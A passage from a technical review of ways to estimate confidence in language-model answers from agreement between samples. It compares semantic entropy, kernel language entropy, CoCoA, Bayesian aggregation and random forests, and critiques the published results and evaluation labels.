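When each comparison between answers is a yes-or-no match, an answer's mean similarity is the share of other samples that match it. Like any count, this share estimates how often the model gives that answer, not how often such answers are correct.

When answers are only partly similar, the value also depends on the similarity measure. Switching from Jaccard to Rouge-1 can raise a similarity from 0.5 to 0.67 without making the answers more likely to be correct. A good summary may also have a mean similarity of only 0.4, because there are many good ways to summarise a document.

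Lin and colleagues call their raw scores "hardly interpretable" and recommend calibrating them on labelled questions. The mean can be well calibrated by luck, when the average similarity is close to the model's accuracy. This would explain why Bhattacharjya and colleagues measured calibration errors for it ranging from 0.045 on one dataset to 0.433 on another. A logistic regression on the mean similarity corrects the miscalibration with only two parameters, so it is a natural alternative to Bayesian aggregation for a user who has labels.

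### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, took a different approach and sorted the answers into groups that share a meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further. It has four steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1.
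2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" alone makes no claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the reverse is also true.
3. Estimate each group's probability. With token probabilities, add up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Without them, use the group's share of the samples.
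4. Compute the entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ⋯), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' probabilities. It is 0 if all the answers share a meaning and grows as they spread over more groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how little the model's answers disagree.

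Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using open models from 2023. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. A version that uses only the share of samples in each group did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy cannot detect an error that every sample repeats.

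Semantic entropy scores a question as a whole, whereas Bayesian aggregation scores a particular answer. If the samples split seven to three between "Olympia" and "Corinth", the entropy is 0.61 whichever answer is more common.

This can mislead a user even when there is only one answer to judge. In their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues drew that answer separately, at a temperature of 0.1, and left it out of the entropy calculation. In the earlier example, the model answered "Cyprus pound" at temperature 0, but all ten samples said "euro" in some form. The semantic entropy of those samples is 0, the most reassuring value possible, although none of them supports "Cyprus pound".

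Entropy can also be lower when an answer is more doubtful. If five of ten samples are "Olympia", the entropy is 0.69 when the other five are all "Corinth" and 1.50 when they are five different cities, although "Olympia" has a serious rival only in the first case. The mean similarity of "Olympia" is 4/9 in both cases, so averaging does not distinguish them.

### A posterior for the entropy

Entropy estimates from a few samples are crude. With two samples, the estimate based on each meaning's share of the samples can only be 0 or 0.69. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, therefore estimate entropy with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior over the probabilities of the meanings, update it with the number of samples that have each meaning, and calculate the mean and variance of the entropy under the posterior.

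For example, suppose a question has two possible meanings and every split between them is equally plausible beforehand. If two samples agree, the usual estimate of the entropy is 0, but the posterior mean is 0.46, since two samples could easily agree by chance. After ten agreeing samples, the posterior mean falls to 0.25.

Ciosek and colleagues add two refinements:

- **Token probabilities.** If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, however few samples the user has drawn. The method rules out any distribution that violates such a limit.
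- **An unknown number of meanings.** The method learns how many meanings questions typically have from 200 other questions, which don't need labels for correctness.

The user can keep sampling until the variance of the entropy is low enough, which spends more samples on harder questions.

Across three models and four sets of questions, this estimator had an average AUROC of 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for the version based on shares. With five samples, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76. Overall, this estimator needed 59% as many samples as the version based on shares to reach the same AUROC.

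Like the Bayesian stopping rules for counting, this estimator does not aim at correctness. Its posterior describes only how varied the model's answers are.

### Three answers that do not form groups

Grouping assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Lin and colleagues point out that a classifier's judgments aren't guaranteed to follow this rule. Suppose two answers count as the same when their similarity is above 0.5. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C also have 0.8, and A and C have only 0.3, then B counts as the same as both A and C, but A and C count as different.

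To save comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. The result then depends on the order of the answers:

- **Starting from A.** B joins A's group. C is too different from A, so it forms its own group. The groups have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64.
- **Starting from B.** A and C both join B's group, and the entropy is 0.

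Starting from C also gives 0.64. The three answers are the same in every case, so only their order causes the difference between 0.64 and 0. Merging any groups connected by a similar pair would remove this effect, but the entropy would then always be 0, however different A and C were.

Bayesian aggregation doesn't group the answers. The earlier worked example used a prior of 0.4 and the curves Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4). With those curves, a similarity of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 16, and a similarity of 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of 0.184.

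| Answer | Similarities | Mean similarity | Product of the ratios | Posterior odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 256 | 171 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.66 |

Suppose the question is when a television service launched, and A is "1 October 1998", B is "1998" and C is "5 October 1998". An entropy of 0.64 correctly reflects the disagreement between the two dates, but the grouping puts "1998" with only one of them, although it fits both equally well. An entropy of 0 is reasonable if only the year matters, but it does not reflect the conflict between the dates.

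The Bayesian confidences don't depend on the order and are highest for "1998", the safest answer if the user wants the year. But 0.99 is far too high for two overlapping comparisons, and "1998" would get the same confidence if A and C had nothing in common. A and C get 0.66 each, although at most one of them can be right. An answer can also be similar to all the others because it is vague, so the answer with the highest confidence, "1998", is inadequate if the user needs the exact day. The mean similarity ranks the answers in the same order without using any labels.

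Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of this. They asked a model when BSkyB's digital service launched, and some samples gave only the year while others gave the full date. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question as uncertain. Grouping answers by mutual entailment is usually reasonable, however. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), it agreed with a human's grouping on roughly 80–90% of pairs of answers.

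### Methods that use the whole network

With ten answers, Bayesian aggregation and the mean similarity use only the nine pairs that include the scored answer, while graph methods use all 45.

**Eccentricity**, from Lin and colleagues, measures how far an answer is from the centre of all the answers. To turn similarities into positions, the method rescales the network's links so that well-connected answers don't dominate, then calculates a few coordinates for each answer that place similar answers close together. These coordinates come from eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. An answer's confidence is minus its distance from the average position. With two coordinates in the three-answer example, B is 0.04 from the centre, while A and C are each 0.71 away.

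Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20 for eccentricity on CoQA, Spider and TriviaQA. These are so far below 0.5 that the score must contain information but rank answers in reverse. Leaving out the minus sign would cause this. Reversing the ranking would give 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, close to the results for the arithmetic mean, so the reported figures are poor evidence against eccentricity.

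Lin and colleagues use the same matrix to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers have, and the estimate can be fractional. In the three-answer example, it is 1.34 regardless of order.

**Kernel language entropy** is a version of semantic entropy without strict groups. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method works as follows:

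1. Link every pair of answers. Each direction of the comparison adds 1 to the strength of the link if one answer entails the other, 0.5 if the relation is neutral and 0 if they contradict each other.
2. Let similarity spread through the network, so that two answers count as partly alike if both resemble a third. The formula is K = e^(−tL), where L is the unscaled graph Laplacian and a larger t spreads similarity further.
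3. Rescale K so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and compute their entropy as if they were the probabilities of groups. If all the answers are alike, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

Nikitin and colleagues proved that, for any grouping, some choice of K makes the result equal to semantic entropy, so their method is more general. With the similarities from the three-answer example as link strengths, the entropy is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.26 for t = 2. The order of the answers no longer matters, but the value is meaningful only when compared with the values for other questions at the same t.

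Over five sets of questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.79 for both Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for semantic entropy. Settings that Nikitin and colleagues chose without labels did about as well as settings tuned on labelled examples. The researchers did not compare the method with mean similarity, so the gain may come from using partial similarity rather than from the more elaborate calculation. Like semantic entropy, the method gives one score per question.

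In theory, the unused pairs should help to judge an answer by showing whether it has a strong rival, but Lin and colleagues found little difference between their graph scores and more difference between similarity measures. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) suggests combining several of these scores into one confidence estimate. They all start from the same comparisons, so a user who has computed one can add the others with almost no extra computation.

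### Average dissimilarity as an expected loss

Decision theory gives the mean similarity a more exact interpretation. Suppose the loss from giving an answer y when the truth is y′ is 1 − s(y, y′), so an answer identical to the truth has zero loss. The user doesn't know the truth, but can treat it as another random answer from the same model. The expected loss of an answer is then its average dissimilarity to the samples, and the answer with the lowest expected loss is the one with the highest mean similarity. In the three-answer example, the expected losses are 0.2 for B and 0.45 for A and C.

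The weakness of treating the truth as if it were a random draw from the model is that an error repeated in every sample gets an expected loss of 0.

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) builds on this interpretation. It multiplies the average dissimilarity by a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model, such as −ln p, where p is the probability of the answer's exact wording. For example, if two answers both have an average dissimilarity of 0.37 but have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.35, their scores are 0.22 × 0.37 = 0.08 and 1.05 × 0.37 = 0.39. The first answer is the safer choice because its score is lower.

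The table shows results averaged over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores measure how well each method selects outputs to discard, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
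| CoCoA (both of the above) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The combination did best on all three tasks. For summaries, however, average dissimilarity was nearly useless, and most of the information came from the token probabilities. Bayesian aggregation uses only the similarities, so it may also do poorly on summaries. Part of the problem may be the similarity measure, since Vashurin and colleagues got better results for summaries with one that compares texts in sections.

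Replacing the scored answer's own dissimilarity with the average over all pairs of samples made the results worse. This supports scoring the answer rather than the question when the user has a particular answer to judge.

CoCoA needs token probabilities. A version that takes less compute also needs the model's internal states. It uses a small network trained to predict the average dissimilarity from those states, so it needs no extra samples at inference time and no labels for training.

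### Entropy of plain answers

For short answers, a simple program may be able to replace the entailment classifier. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models, extracted the final number or letter from each answer, and calculated the entropy of these values. The AUROC of this entropy ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was statistically indistinguishable from that of semantic entropy.

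The comparison provides little evidence about entailment, because its version of semantic entropy also grouped the answers by exact match. The paper itself describes the two measures as functionally equivalent on these tasks. The overall AUROCs are also misleadingly high. On 30 of the prompts, the model had to follow a rule, such as avoiding digits, and the program recorded only whether each answer obeyed it. The entropy was therefore calculated from the correctness of the answers, which helps to explain an AUROC of 0.96 on those prompts. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics questions.

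### The methods side by side

Bayesian aggregation is the only method in the table designed to directly estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It is also the only one that always needs labelled answers. The others need them only if the user wants to turn their scores into probabilities.

| Method | Labelled answers needed | What it scores | Is the output a probability of correctness? | Main weakness |
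|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | No | An answer | No | The scale depends on the similarity measure |
| Geometric or harmonic mean | No | An answer | No | One score near 0 can decide the result |
| Semantic entropy | No | A question | No | Partial similarity has to become a yes-or-no grouping |
| Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy | No, but it needs other questions to learn how many meanings are typical | A question | No, the posterior is for the entropy | It needs the same grouping as semantic entropy |
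| Eccentricity | No | An answer or a question | No | The distances are hard to interpret |
| Kernel language entropy | No | A question | No | The value depends on how far similarity spreads |
| CoCoA | No | An answer | No | It needs token probabilities |
| Entropy of plain answers | No | A question | No | A program has to be able to extract and match the answers |
| Bayesian aggregation | Yes | An answer | Yes, but often too extreme without recalibration | It counts overlapping evidence more than once |

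## Testing the confidence scores and reading the published results

A fair test of Bayesian aggregation compares its confidence scores with those from methods that need less computation, applied to the same samples. It uses new questions with known answers, samples drawn and compared exactly as they were for fitting, and separate measures of calibration and ranking.

The simplest baseline gives every answer the same confidence, the share of correct answers in the training set. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* points out that this constant is perfectly calibrated, so a low calibration error means little unless the method also ranks answers better than chance. The mean similarity is a stronger baseline. A logistic regression on the mean similarity uses the same labels as Bayesian aggregation, so comparing the two shows what the Bayesian formula adds to plain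 recalibration. The most flexible baseline is a classifier trained on all the similarity scores.

Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the user should resample whole questions, with all their answers. Recomputing each measure on many such resamples gives an estimate of how much of a difference could be due to chance.

### Adaptive calibration error and accuracy from top selection

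Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers, called bins. The common version, expected calibration error, uses bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and weights each bin by the number of answers in it. Confidences from Bayesian aggregation crowd near 0 and 1, so the middle bins would be almost empty. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) instead sorts the answers by confidence and puts the same number in each bin:

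ACE = (|acc₁ − conf₁| + ⋯ + |acc_B − conf_B|) / B

Here B is the number of bins, acc is the share of correct answers in a bin, and conf is the bin's average confidence. Bhattacharjya and colleagues use five bins.

Another measure is accuracy from top selection (ATS), the share of questions for which the answer with the highest confidence is correct.

Suppose a model gives two answers to each of five questions, A to E. The table sorts the ten answers into five bins.

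| Confidences | Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90 | A, B | Both | 0.925 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | B, C | The one at 0.85 | 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 0.70, 0.60 | D, A | The one at 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.40, 0.30 | E, C | The one at 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.20, 0.10 | D, E | Neither | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The gaps add up to 0.85, so ACE is 0.85/5 = 0.17. The answers with the highest confidence are correct for A, B and D and wrong for C and E, so ATS is 3/5 = 0.6. Choosing at random would give 0.5 on average. No method could exceed 0.8, because both answers to E are wrong.

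ATS tests only the choice between answers to the same question. A score that is the same for every answer to a question, such as semantic entropy, does no better than chance on ATS. AUROC, which is 21/25 or 0.84 in this example, pools all the questions, so a method can do well on it just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

### A classifier trained on the similarities

Bhattacharjya and colleagues propose using a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as the classifier. A decision tree sorts answers with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the similarity to the third sample is above 0.6. The training program picks the tests that best separate correct answers from wrong ones. Each series of tests ends in a group of training answers, and the share of correct answers in that group becomes the tree's confidence score for any new answer that lands there. The forest averages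 the confidence scores from many trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. They limit each tree to four tests in a row, so it has at most 16 final groups.

A forest avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly because it never multiplies likelihood ratios. In the earlier example of five identical samples, where each match triples the odds, Bayesian aggregation raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.996. A tree splits on one of the five copied scores, and 75% of the answers with a match are correct. Every answer in that group also has a match on the other four copies, so they cannot divide the group further, and the confidence stays at 0.75.

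A forest can also learn to lower confidence as agreement rises. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, answers with one match were correct 44% of the time and answers with five matches only 7% of the time. A tree could easily separate these two groups by testing the mean similarity, but would find it harder with only the individual scores, since four tests cover at most four of the nine comparisons. But individual scores, if they stay in sampling order, let the forest treat agreement with a high-temperature sample differently from agreement with a low-temperature one. The Bayesian formula cannot make this distinction because it uses the same two curves for every score.

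However, the forest has many more parameters to learn than the Bayesian model, which has five, and it needs retraining if the number of samples changes.

A classifier can also use information about the question. *Improved Confidence Estimates* gave logistic regressions and random forests several existing uncertainty scores, along with the language model's record on the 20 most similar labelled questions. That record estimates the question's difficulty more directly than similarities between answers do. Across three GPT-4.1 models and Llama 4 Maverick, the classifier had a higher AUROC than any single score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, it reached 0.774, compared with 0.715 for the best single score. The study did not test Bayesian aggregation.

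### Results on questions, summaries and database requests

The main experiment in *SIMBA UQ* covers CoQA (questions about a passage), SamSum (summaries of chat conversations) and Spider (database requests). For CoQA and SamSum, Bhattacharjya and colleagues took the first 1,000 items of the validation data and generated answers with Llama 3.3 70B and IBM's smaller Granite 3.1 8B. For Spider, they used 1,034 requests and two code-writing models, Code Llama 34B and Granite 34B Code. The table gives averages over the five random splits into training and test halves. These results use the 15 lower-temperature answers per question and Jaccard similarity.

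| Dataset and model | ACE, mean similarity | ACE, Bayesian | ACE, forest | AUROC, mean similarity | AUROC, Bayesian | AUROC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CoQA, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.206 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SamSum, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SamSum, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.911 | 0.060 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
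| Spider, Code Llama 34B | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.036 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spider, Granite 34B Code | 0.070 | 0.317 | 0.034 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On CoQA, Bayesian aggregation is much better than the mean on both measures. Its highest-confidence answer is also correct more often, on 38% of questions with Llama 3.3 70B and 17% with Granite, compared with 27% and 5% for the mean.

On SamSum and Spider, Bayesian aggregation loses its advantage. In all four cases, the two methods have the same ATS and nearly the same AUROC, and Bayesian aggregation is worse calibrated. A user who fitted it on these tasks would have labelled hundreds of questions to get nearly the same ranking quality with less accurate probabilities.

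The forest is better calibrated than Bayesian aggregation in all six rows and ranks answers at least as well. Its low calibration errors are less impressive than they look, because training on labels is enough to produce good calibration on similar data, even from a nearly useless score. Bhattacharjya and colleagues also trained a forest on only each answer's average token probability. For Llama's summaries, that forest had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, but its ACE was 0.056, close to the 0.046 of the forest that used similarities. The stronger evidence for the forest that used similarities is its AUROC of 0.86 for Granite's summaries, where the other two methods reached 0.72.

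### Six similarity measures on one dataset

An appendix compares similarity measures on BIRD, the harder set of database requests, using Code Llama. This time the researchers scored all 30 answers to each request. Besides the measures described earlier, they tested one by Makiyama and colleagues that splits SQL queries into clauses and compares their contents.

| Similarity measure | ACE, mean similarity | ACE, Bayesian | ACE, forest | AUROC, mean similarity | AUROC, Bayesian | AUROC, forest |
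|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.226 | 0.126 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Rouge-1 | 0.388 | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Rouge-L | 0.360 | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SQL clauses | 0.112 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Query type | 0.484 | 0.188 | 0.136 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Bayesian aggregation is better calibrated than the mean with five of the six measures. The mean's error ranges from 0.112 to 0.557 because it depends on each measure's scale. Fitting removes most of this dependence. For example, switching from Jaccard to Rouge-1 raises the mean's error from 0.226 to 0.388 but hardly affects the Bayesian method or the forest.

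Bayesian aggregation improves ranking most with embedding cosine, raising the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78. The mean's large calibration error suggests that most cosines are high, even between queries that give different results. When scores are close to 1, small differences in 1 − s barely change the mean, but they have a larger effect on the Beta curves, which use the logarithm of 1 − s.

These results make Bayesian aggregation look better than the Spider results do, but the choice of answers to score may be part of the reason. The same researchers also scored only the 15 lower-temperature answers to the BIRD requests, with the same model and Jaccard, and the mean's ACE was 0.096 instead of 0.226. They do not report Bayesian aggregation for those answers, so its advantage on BIRD may not extend to the answers a user would consider.

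A logistic regression on the similarities had an ACE of 0.114 with Jaccard and between 0.097 and 0.099 with Rouge-1, Rouge-L and embedding cosine. It was better calibrated than Bayesian aggregation with each of the six similarity measures, and its AUROC was never more than 0.01 lower. A model much simpler than a forest can therefore provide most of the improvement in calibration.

### Missing and doubtful figures

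The table with the lower BIRD error covers six datasets: BIRD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA, two sets of news summaries, and Spider-Realistic, a version of Spider with less explicit wording. Its errors range from 0.003 to 0.089 for the forest and from 0.075 to 0.433 for the mean. The table doesn't include Bayesian aggregation, so these errors are not evidence about the Bayesian formula. Counting results in the appendix, Bhattacharjya and colleagues report on Bayesian aggregation for only four of their nine datasets.

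Some of the figures in the preprint's main table also look wrong. Accuracy and confidence both lie between 0 and 1, so neither the gap between them in a bin nor the average gap can exceed 1. Yet the table lists ACEs of 1.195, 1.099 and 1.004 for a baseline that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of its reply as the confidence score. Either some of the scores were outside the range from 0 to 1, or the calculation did not follow the formula.

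The Bayesian ACE of 0.911 for Granite's summaries is also suspicious. It is identical to the true-or-false baseline's figure on the same data, including the error margin of 0.013. It falls within the range of the baseline's other errors (0.784 to 1.195) but is far above the Bayesian method's other errors in the table (0.028 to 0.322). The most likely explanation is that someone copied the baseline's figure into the wrong row.

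The row that favours Bayesian aggregation most, CoQA with Llama 3.3 70B, contains a similar coincidence. The mean similarity and the average token probability have the same ACE, 0.272 ± 0.019, and the same ATS, 0.27 ± 0.01. Average token probability has an ACE of at least 0.325 on every other dataset, so 0.272 is more typical of the mean similarity, and the comparison with 0.093 is probably sound. Anyone who relies on these figures should still check them against the version that Bhattacharjya and colleagues published in the *Findings* of the EMNLP 2025 conference. Leaving out the 0.911 does not change the overall pattern, because Bayesian aggregation is also worse calibrated than the mean in the other three summary and database results.

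### Testing whether dependence is the cause

Bhattacharjya and colleagues suspect that the conditional independence assumption causes the poor calibration, but they do not test this. The cause could also be the Beta curves or the treatment of scores of exactly 0 or 1. The researchers did vary the number of samples on CoQA, which should change any overconfidence caused by dependence, but they report those results only for the mean and the forest.

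A user can separate these causes without drawing new samples:

1. Score each answer against just one other sample. With a single comparison, the formula does not rely on independence, so any calibration error beyond chance comes from the prior or the curves.
2. Replace the curves with the observed share of scores in each of ten ranges, with separate shares for exactly 0 and exactly 1. This keeps small errors in the curves from building up when there are many comparisons.
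3. Add more comparisons. If the calibration error is small at first and then grows, dependence is the likely cause.

### How the labels can favour similarity methods

The correctness labels for CoQA and SamSum come from a Rouge-L threshold, and Rouge-L, like Jaccard, depends on shared words. A difference in wording can therefore lower a correct answer's similarity to the other samples and also cause it to be labeled wrong, so that the method appears to detect an error that is not there.

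Suppose ten samples all correctly name Olympia. Six consist of the single word "Olympia", and four are differently worded sentences of seven words. If the reference is "Olympia", the short answers have a Rouge-L of 1 and count as correct, while the sentences have a Rouge-L of 0.25 and count as wrong. Each short answer has a Jaccard similarity of 1 to the other five short answers and 1/7 to each of the four sentences, which gives a mean of 0.62. If the sentences have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, their mean is only 0.26. Every answer labelled correct therefore scores above every answer labelled wrong, so the AUROC is 1 even though all ten answers are right.

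Grading a wrong answer as correct has the same effect. If the reference is a full sentence, a sampled sentence that names the wrong city can pass the threshold because most of its words match. It will also be similar to the other samples, for the same reason.

The published figures suggest that the rule rejected many correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, average token probability had an ACE of 0.913 on Natural Questions and 0.914 on TriviaQA. Gaps this large between confidence and accuracy are possible only if confidence is near 1 and nearly all answers count as wrong, or the reverse. Models rarely choose tokens with average probabilities near 0, so at most about 9% of the answers can have counted as correct. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), another language model judged the answers of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and accepted 67% on TriviaQA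 and 45% on an open version of Natural Questions. The prompts were different, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

When so few answers count as correct, a low calibration error is also easy to get. If 5% of answers pass the rule, a method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.05 has an error close to 0. The forest's ACE of 0.003 on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

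Bhattacharjya and colleagues found similar trends on CoQA with Rouge-L thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but changing the threshold does not remove the bias, because Rouge-L still scores answers by shared words. The results for Spider and BIRD are more trustworthy in this respect, because their labels come from running the queries. On Spider, Bayesian aggregation has no advantage in ranking. It has none on SamSum either, where the labels do use Rouge-L, so label bias cannot fully explain the good results on CoQA.

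For questions, a language model can supply the labels instead. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o judged both whether answers were correct and whether pairs of answers meant the same. A human check of 100 judgments of correctness and 200 of similarity gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, using the same judge for both tasks could bring back the bias, because a judge that fails to recognise an unusual wording may both mark the answer wrong and give it a low similarity to the others. It is safer to use different methods for the labels and the similarities, and to have people check some of the labels for both short and long answers.

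### A second test with different labels

Yu and colleagues provide a useful check on the original results because they combined Jaccard similarities with labels from a judge, GPT-4.1 nano. They sampled 16 answers, at a temperature of 0.7, for each of 1,000 questions from four datasets: HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, and MS MARCO, which contains web searches. They divided the questions into five groups, keeping all the answers to a question in the same group, and scored each group with a model fitted on the other four. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with expected calibration error (ECE) instead of ACE. The forest also used token probabilities.

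| Model | ECE, mean similarity | ECE, Bayesian | ECE, forest | AUROC, mean similarity | AUROC, Bayesian | AUROC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.115 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.039 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Bayesian aggregation again ranks about as well as the mean but is worse calibrated on average. The large gain in ranking seen on CoQA does not reappear, although these questions are also mostly short and factual. The forest is the best calibrated for all three models, but for Qwen it ranks questions clearly worse than the two simpler methods.

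The results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. Bayesian aggregation was better calibrated than the mean for all three models on HotpotQA but worse for all three on TriviaQA. It was better in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

For Qwen on TriviaQA, the Bayesian error was 0.497. Half of Qwen's answers were correct, so giving nearly every question the same confidence, close to 0 or close to 1, would produce about this error. Yet the AUROC was 0.82, so small differences between the confidences still ranked the questions well. Qwen's answers were very short. Across the four datasets, 16 answers plus the prompt averaged about 200 tokens. Short answers produce many Jaccard scores of exactly 0 or 1, so the error could come from poor treatment of those scores as much as from dependence.

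This test measures how well a method identifies which questions to trust, not which answers. Yu and colleagues averaged the confidences of all 16 answers to a question and compared the result with the share that were correct. For AUROC, they counted a question as correct if at least half its answers were. Skill at picking the right answer from a divided set would therefore do little to improve a method's score.

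Their main aim was to change the models so that agreement becomes better evidence. During training, they rewarded correct answers, and gave an extra reward to correct answers that agreed with other samples and to wrong answers that did not. Discouraging agreement between wrong answers should lower the collision probability, C. After this training, the Bayesian score's calibration error fell from 0.305 to 0.167 for Qwen and from 0.195 to 0.159 for Llama, and its AUROC rose for all three models. The mean similarity was still better calibrated for each model. Only someone who can train the model can use this approach.

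### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

These two tests of Bayesian aggregation used only models from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to test the formula on a current commercial model or on a model trained for long reasoning. The older results may not carry over, since Althoubi found that reasoning makes errors rarer but more likely to repeat, which changes both the prior and the curves.

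Researchers also do not appear to have fitted the formula on one kind of question and tested it on another. Bhattacharjya and colleagues limited their experiments to training and test data from the same source and left other cases to future work. Yu and colleagues call three of their datasets "out-of-distribution", but they mean relative to the questions used to train the language models. They do not report fitting the Bayesian parameters on one dataset and testing them on another.

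A user can run a basic version of this test by leaving a whole subject, or a whole group of databases, out of the fitting data. Calibration is likely to suffer more than ranking. A wrong prior makes all the confidences too high or too low without changing their order. With a fixed number of samples, the yes-or-no model also still ranks answers by their number of matches, as long as it treats a match as evidence of correctness. If agreement is weaker evidence in the new subject, the ranking of answers there can still be poor, but counting matches would rank them equally poorly.
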